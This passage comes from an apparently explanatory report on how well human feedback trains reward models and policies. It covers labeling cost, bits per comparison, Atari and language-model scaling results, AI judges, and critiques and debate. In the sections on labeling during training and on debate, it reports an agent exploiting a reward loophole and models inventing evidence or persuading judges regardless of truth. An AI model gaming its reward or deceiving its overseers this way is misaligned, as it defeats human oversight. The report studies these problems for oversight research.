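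A year later, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a judge could label 750 comparisons an hour, so their largest schedule of 6,800 took about nine hours. The demonstrations took much less time. At 15 decisions per second of play, the expert spent about 12 minutes recording Private Eye, 20 on Montezuma's Revenge and 84 on Qbert. At the assumed labeling rate, a judge can make about 250 comparisons in 20 minutes. Since 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, recording demonstrations was a far better use of 20 minutes for that game.

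Judging long or technical work costs much more. The students in Wen and colleagues' study had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. At ten minutes each, 5,000 judgments would take 833 hours instead of five. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the labour would cost about $42,000, more than a thousand times the 2017 figure. Comparing two programs could take twice as long.

### Why a comparison carries at most one bit

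A choice between two options has two possible answers, so it conveys at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. It conveys a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the judge never errs. If the judge picks the wrong option with probability e, the most that an answer can convey is

1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The judges in the 2018 experiments mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, which leaves 0.71 to 0.53 bits per answer. At 750 answers an hour, that is about 400 to 535 bits an hour, in line with the few hundred that Ibarz and colleagues estimated. Letting judges declare a tie raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per answer, but only if all three answers are equally likely.

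The judge's answers are less useful when they are predictable. If a reward model correctly gives a 90 per cent probability that the judge will prefer clip 1, the answer conveys at most 0.47 bits on average.

A choice between two options provides at most one bit, however much effort goes into it. A student who spends ten minutes deciding whether a program works can make six such judgments an hour, which provide at most six bits. The more effort a judgment takes, the more reason there is to ask for more than a choice, such as the line where the program fails.

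### More labels on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested schedules of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 labels. The smaller schedules were scaled-down versions of the largest, starting with 83 to 250 labels instead of 500. The table shows the effect of additional synthetic labels.

| Game | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | Scores rise | No gain |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Scores rise | No progress on any schedule |
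| Private Eye | Scores rise | No progress on any schedule |
| Qbert | Scores rise | 7,800 points with 3,400 labels, 5,800 with 6,800 |
| BeamRider | Scores rise | Scores peak with few labels, then fall |
| Enduro | No gain | Scores rise |
| Pong | Near the maximum with few labels | Near the maximum with few labels |
| Breakout | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Seaquest | No clear trend | No clear trend |

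More labels helped mainly when the agent produced new behavior for the judge to compare. In Montezuma's Revenge, extra comparisons only produced more ties until demonstrations led the agent to places where the judge's choice made a difference. In Enduro, the demonstrations were poor and counteracted the feedback.

The flat results have other causes. Pong needed few synthetic labels, Breakout scores varied too much between runs to show a trend, and hiding the end of the game held Seaquest scores down on every schedule.

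Across all nine games, adding demonstrations helped more than doubling the number of labels. On the normalised scale that Ibarz and colleagues used, the agent's lowest score in any game with 3,400 labels plus demonstrations and automatic labels was higher than its median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

Most of their attempts to get more out of each label failed. Asking for comparisons between two demonstration clips made no difference. Starting the reward model with layers from a network trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games, and a method for learning from unlabelled frames improved results little.

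### More comparisons and larger reward models

Language-model developers can use far more comparisons, partly because they get many of them from websites and other language models. They usually measure the result by the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the answer the judge preferred (random guessing would score 50 per cent).

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for comparisons of helpfulness:

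accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many comparisons add 3.5 percentage points to accuracy, and a model ten times as large adds 1.6. Raising accuracy from 72 to 80 per cent with data alone would take about 17 million comparisons, if the formula still held at that scale. On a different dataset, of summaries, accuracy changed so abruptly with model size that no simple formula was possible.

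These gains apply to pairs like those in the training data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models. More examples from the same dataset often didn't help and sometimes hurt. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

A much larger experiment used votes that people had cast for their own reasons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the winner. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on three kinds of pairs:

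- **Flawed answers.** One answer contains a planted error or misses the question. Models of every size steadily improved with more data.
- **Questions with a known answer.** The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the tests. The 7-billion model improved on some but got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
- **Matters of taste.** No model kept improving with more data, and some got worse.

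The third result is the most relevant here, because a checker or a reference answer is most likely to exist for the first two kinds of question. Wang and colleagues think the voters and the test judges may have had different preferences. As training went on, their models relied less on an answer's length and formatting, while some of the test judges still favoured long answers. After adjusting for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help. If the voters' preferences differ from the judges', more votes only train the model to match the voters' preferences more closely.

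### How 40 million pairs became 26 million

Selecting and relabelling data can do more than adding it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They spent their human labels on finding the reward model's mistakes:

1. People label a set of pairs under a strict protocol. These labels test the reward model and are not its training data.
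2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, and the human labels reveal where it is wrong or unsure.
3. A program fetches unlabelled pairs that resemble each human-labelled one. It fetches eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
4. Several language models label the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in front of them as examples.

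The program fetches four new pairs when p = 0.6 but only one when p = 0.95, so most new labels go where the reward model is weak. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. It then used the resulting reward models to filter and relabel the rest without further human work.

The resulting models did well for their size. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 77.1 over seven benchmarks, while the team's earlier Llama model with 8 billion averaged 69.1. On the benchmark that records real people's choices between chatbots, the smaller model scored 69.1 and the larger one 62.2. Better data can therefore improve predictions of taste, which makes it less likely that the *WorldPM* result is a general limit.

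Larger models also scored higher, though each increase in size added less. Models from the Qwen3 family with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8.

Reward models' scores on one benchmark do not reliably predict even their scores on another. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, those that scored above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer tests than those that scored about 80.

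### From a more accurate reward model to a better agent

Much of the improvement in a reward model may not carry over to the policy, which is what a developer wants to improve. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) measured both the reward models and the policies trained with them. The reward models learned from preferences in general conversation and from correctness labels in mathematics and programming, so this is not a test of preferences alone.

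More data clearly improved the reward model. On mathematics, best-of-n results rose with more questions or more solutions, and for the same amount of data, new questions helped more than extra solutions to existing ones. With the same reward models, reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains than best-of-n sampling. The table shows the average score on five tests for a 9-billion-parameter policy, which scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning with PPO.

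| Answers sampled per question in training | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

A reward model more than three times as large added 1.2 points in the first row and 0.6 in the second. But on a separate test of general conversation, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fit noise in the preference data.

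Training the policy on more questions didn't make up for this. Test scores rose quickly at the start of training and then barely moved, while the predicted reward kept climbing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even reports that performance dropped noticeably when the team increased the share of newly collected questions it used from 10 per cent to 20 or 50. The extra questions were used to train the policy and added no labels for the reward model.

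Stronger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4 per cent on reasoning tests, but a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9 per cent. The larger policy may have had less room to improve, or the reward model may have been too weak to improve it further, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

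In another comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter reward models on two preference datasets, starting either from an ordinary language model or from one first trained on the forum votes. The last row gives the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, when the reward model picks the best of 64 answers.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | The same, after forum votes | 800,000 comparisons | The same, after forum votes |
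|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: mathematics | 69.9 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Reward model: code | 60.8 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Reward model: people's choices | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Chosen answers: Arena Hard | 88.5 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

The forum votes were most useful when other comparisons were scarce. They improved accuracy on mathematics and code far more than they improved the chosen answers, partly because those answers already scored close to 90. With 7-billion-parameter models, which had more room to improve, the forum votes raised the Arena Hard score from 65.9 to 70.3 with the smaller dataset.

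Reinforcement learning with these reward models gave mixed gains. A 32-billion-parameter policy improved from 56.6 to 64.5 on the team's own programming test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 on open questions. The abstract reports gains of 4 to 8 per cent on the in-house tests, but only three of the five had gains in that range. Language models also graded these tests, so some of the improvement could come from preferences that the reward model and the grader share.

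No experiment covered here varies the number of human comparisons over a wide range and then has human judges evaluate the trained policy. The study behind Aouad and colleagues' law of diminishing returns comes closest to covering such a range, but it used labels from a model and did not train a policy.

### Better labels

Labels from careful judges seem to depend less on length and formatting. Wang and colleagues adjusted their test results for length, lists, headings and bold type. The adjustment made little difference on a dataset from trained annotators, but a large difference on votes from a public website and on labels from GPT-4. Expertise may not be the cause, since the trained annotators also followed written guidelines, had to reach a consensus with colleagues and were subject to quality control, and the three datasets contained different questions.

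Liu and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine when labeling factual answers. To label code, annotators had a language model run it, so they could see what the program did instead of guessing whether it worked. Annotators could also consult language models about difficult pairs but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues report that removing parts of the procedure confirmed the value of the human labels and the protocol.

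Labels can also carry more detail, such as a verdict on every step of a solution. Hou and colleagues generated step labels automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often it reached the correct answer. On mathematics, the resulting reward models picked better answers than models trained only on final results. Their advantage was inconsistent on science questions and programming, for which there were no step labels.

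On Atari, demonstrations provided the most useful extra detail and typically halved the human time needed. A demonstration contains a long sequence of decisions in the right order, rather than the single choice in a comparison.

Collecting labels during training prevents the worst reward hacking, but someone has to be available for the whole run. In the 2018 experiments, people labelled clips only about every six hours, or once every 1.2 million steps, so an agent could exploit a loophole for 22 hours of game time before anyone saw it. At that pace, a full run takes about ten days, with nine hours of labelling spread across it.

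### Language models as judges

A language model can compare answers at any hour for a fraction of what an expert costs. Asking it the same question many times would remove random errors but not errors it makes every time.

The benchmark results that Liu and colleagues collected indicate that most of the errors are of the second kind. The 70-billion-parameter version of J1, a language model trained to compare answers, was right on 72.9 per cent of pairs in a test of correctness. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised this to 73.7 per cent. If the verdicts had been independent and equally accurate, the majority would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 59.2 to 61.9 per cent.

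The way answers are presented can also bias language models' judgments, as the GPT-4 labels showed. To reduce such biases, Liu and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, collected several verdicts from each model and combined the verdicts of different models. Combining models cancels a bias only if the models don't share it.

General-purpose models were not especially good at judging difficult pairs at the time. On JudgeBench, which takes its pairs from hard evaluation questions, GPT-4o scored 59.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.8, while the new 1.7-billion-parameter reward model scored 72.9. Both chatbots date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best judges of 2026 perform.

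AI labels are therefore a good remedy for a shortage of labels, but they don't by themselves help with a task that the labelling model can't judge. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* procedure used human labels partly to catch such failures, but annotators could catch only the mistakes they recognised.

### Critiques and debate

A model can also help a person judge rather than replace them. In a critique, the model points out possible faults in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope in both cases is that checking a specific objection is easier than finding the fault unaided. For example, a reader with three minutes can't search a long story for everything that contradicts an answer, but can check a passage that a critic quotes.

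A critic can help a judge find faults, but it can also introduce errors. In a hypothetical example, a judge assesses 100 programs, half of them faulty. Unaided, the judge accepts all 50 sound programs and catches 20 of the faulty ones, so 70 judgments are right. A critic then finds a real fault in 21 of the 30 faulty programs the judge missed, but invents a fault in 10 of the sound ones. If the judge believes every objection, 81 judgments are right, 41 on faulty programs and 40 on sound ones. If the critic instead invents faults in 25 sound programs, only 66 are right, fewer than the judge got right alone.

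The benefit therefore depends on whether the judge can tell real objections from invented ones. If the objection is that a program breaks on a certain input, the judge could usually settle it by running the program on that input, but there is no comparable check for an objection to an essay's tone.

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose false claims. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, an opponent could have pointed out that the model had invented evidence. But an opponent can also invent evidence, and if the judge can't check the disputed point, the more persuasive side may win even if it is wrong.

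A critic that is rewarded in training for objections that convince the judge has the same incentive as the model it criticises, which is to be persuasive whether or not it is right. The only way to find out whether the critic helps is to measure the judge's accuracy against known answers, and not just the judge's confidence or agreement with the critic.

### Which remedy suits which limit

In the table, "better labels" means more careful judges, clearer instructions, more detailed feedback, or better-chosen pairs. "Help for the judge" means giving judges tools or critiques, or showing them the consequences.

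| Limit | More labels | Better labels | Help for the judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | Yes, with diminishing returns | Yes, through varied questions or demonstrations | Only if it speeds up judging | Good for reward models, but mixed for trained agents: the Atari schedules and the results of Hou and colleagues |
| Lost magnitude | Only if the judge's error rate reveals the size of differences | Yes, through numerical scores or comparisons of whole batches | Little | Proof by Wang, Liu and Jin for an error-free judge; scores beat comparisons on some Atari games but not on robots |
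| Random error | Yes, since independent errors cancel | Yes, including an option to declare a tie | Yes, where the judge lacked time or context | Good with simulated judges, as in the B-Pref results; limited with people |
| A different goal | Mostly no | Yes, through clearer instructions or judges who share the goal | Little | Single human-label runs on Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge; the flat results on taste in *WorldPM* |
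| Uncovered behaviour | Only if they cover the new behaviour | Yes, through labels collected during training | Little | Good on Atari: Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only with frozen reward models |
| A judge who cannot tell | No, if the same mistake recurs | Yes, if other judges can tell | Yes, if the judge can check what the aid reveals | Lang and colleagues' analysis of hidden errors; *RLHS* on simulated outcomes; for critiques and debate, only the reasoning above |
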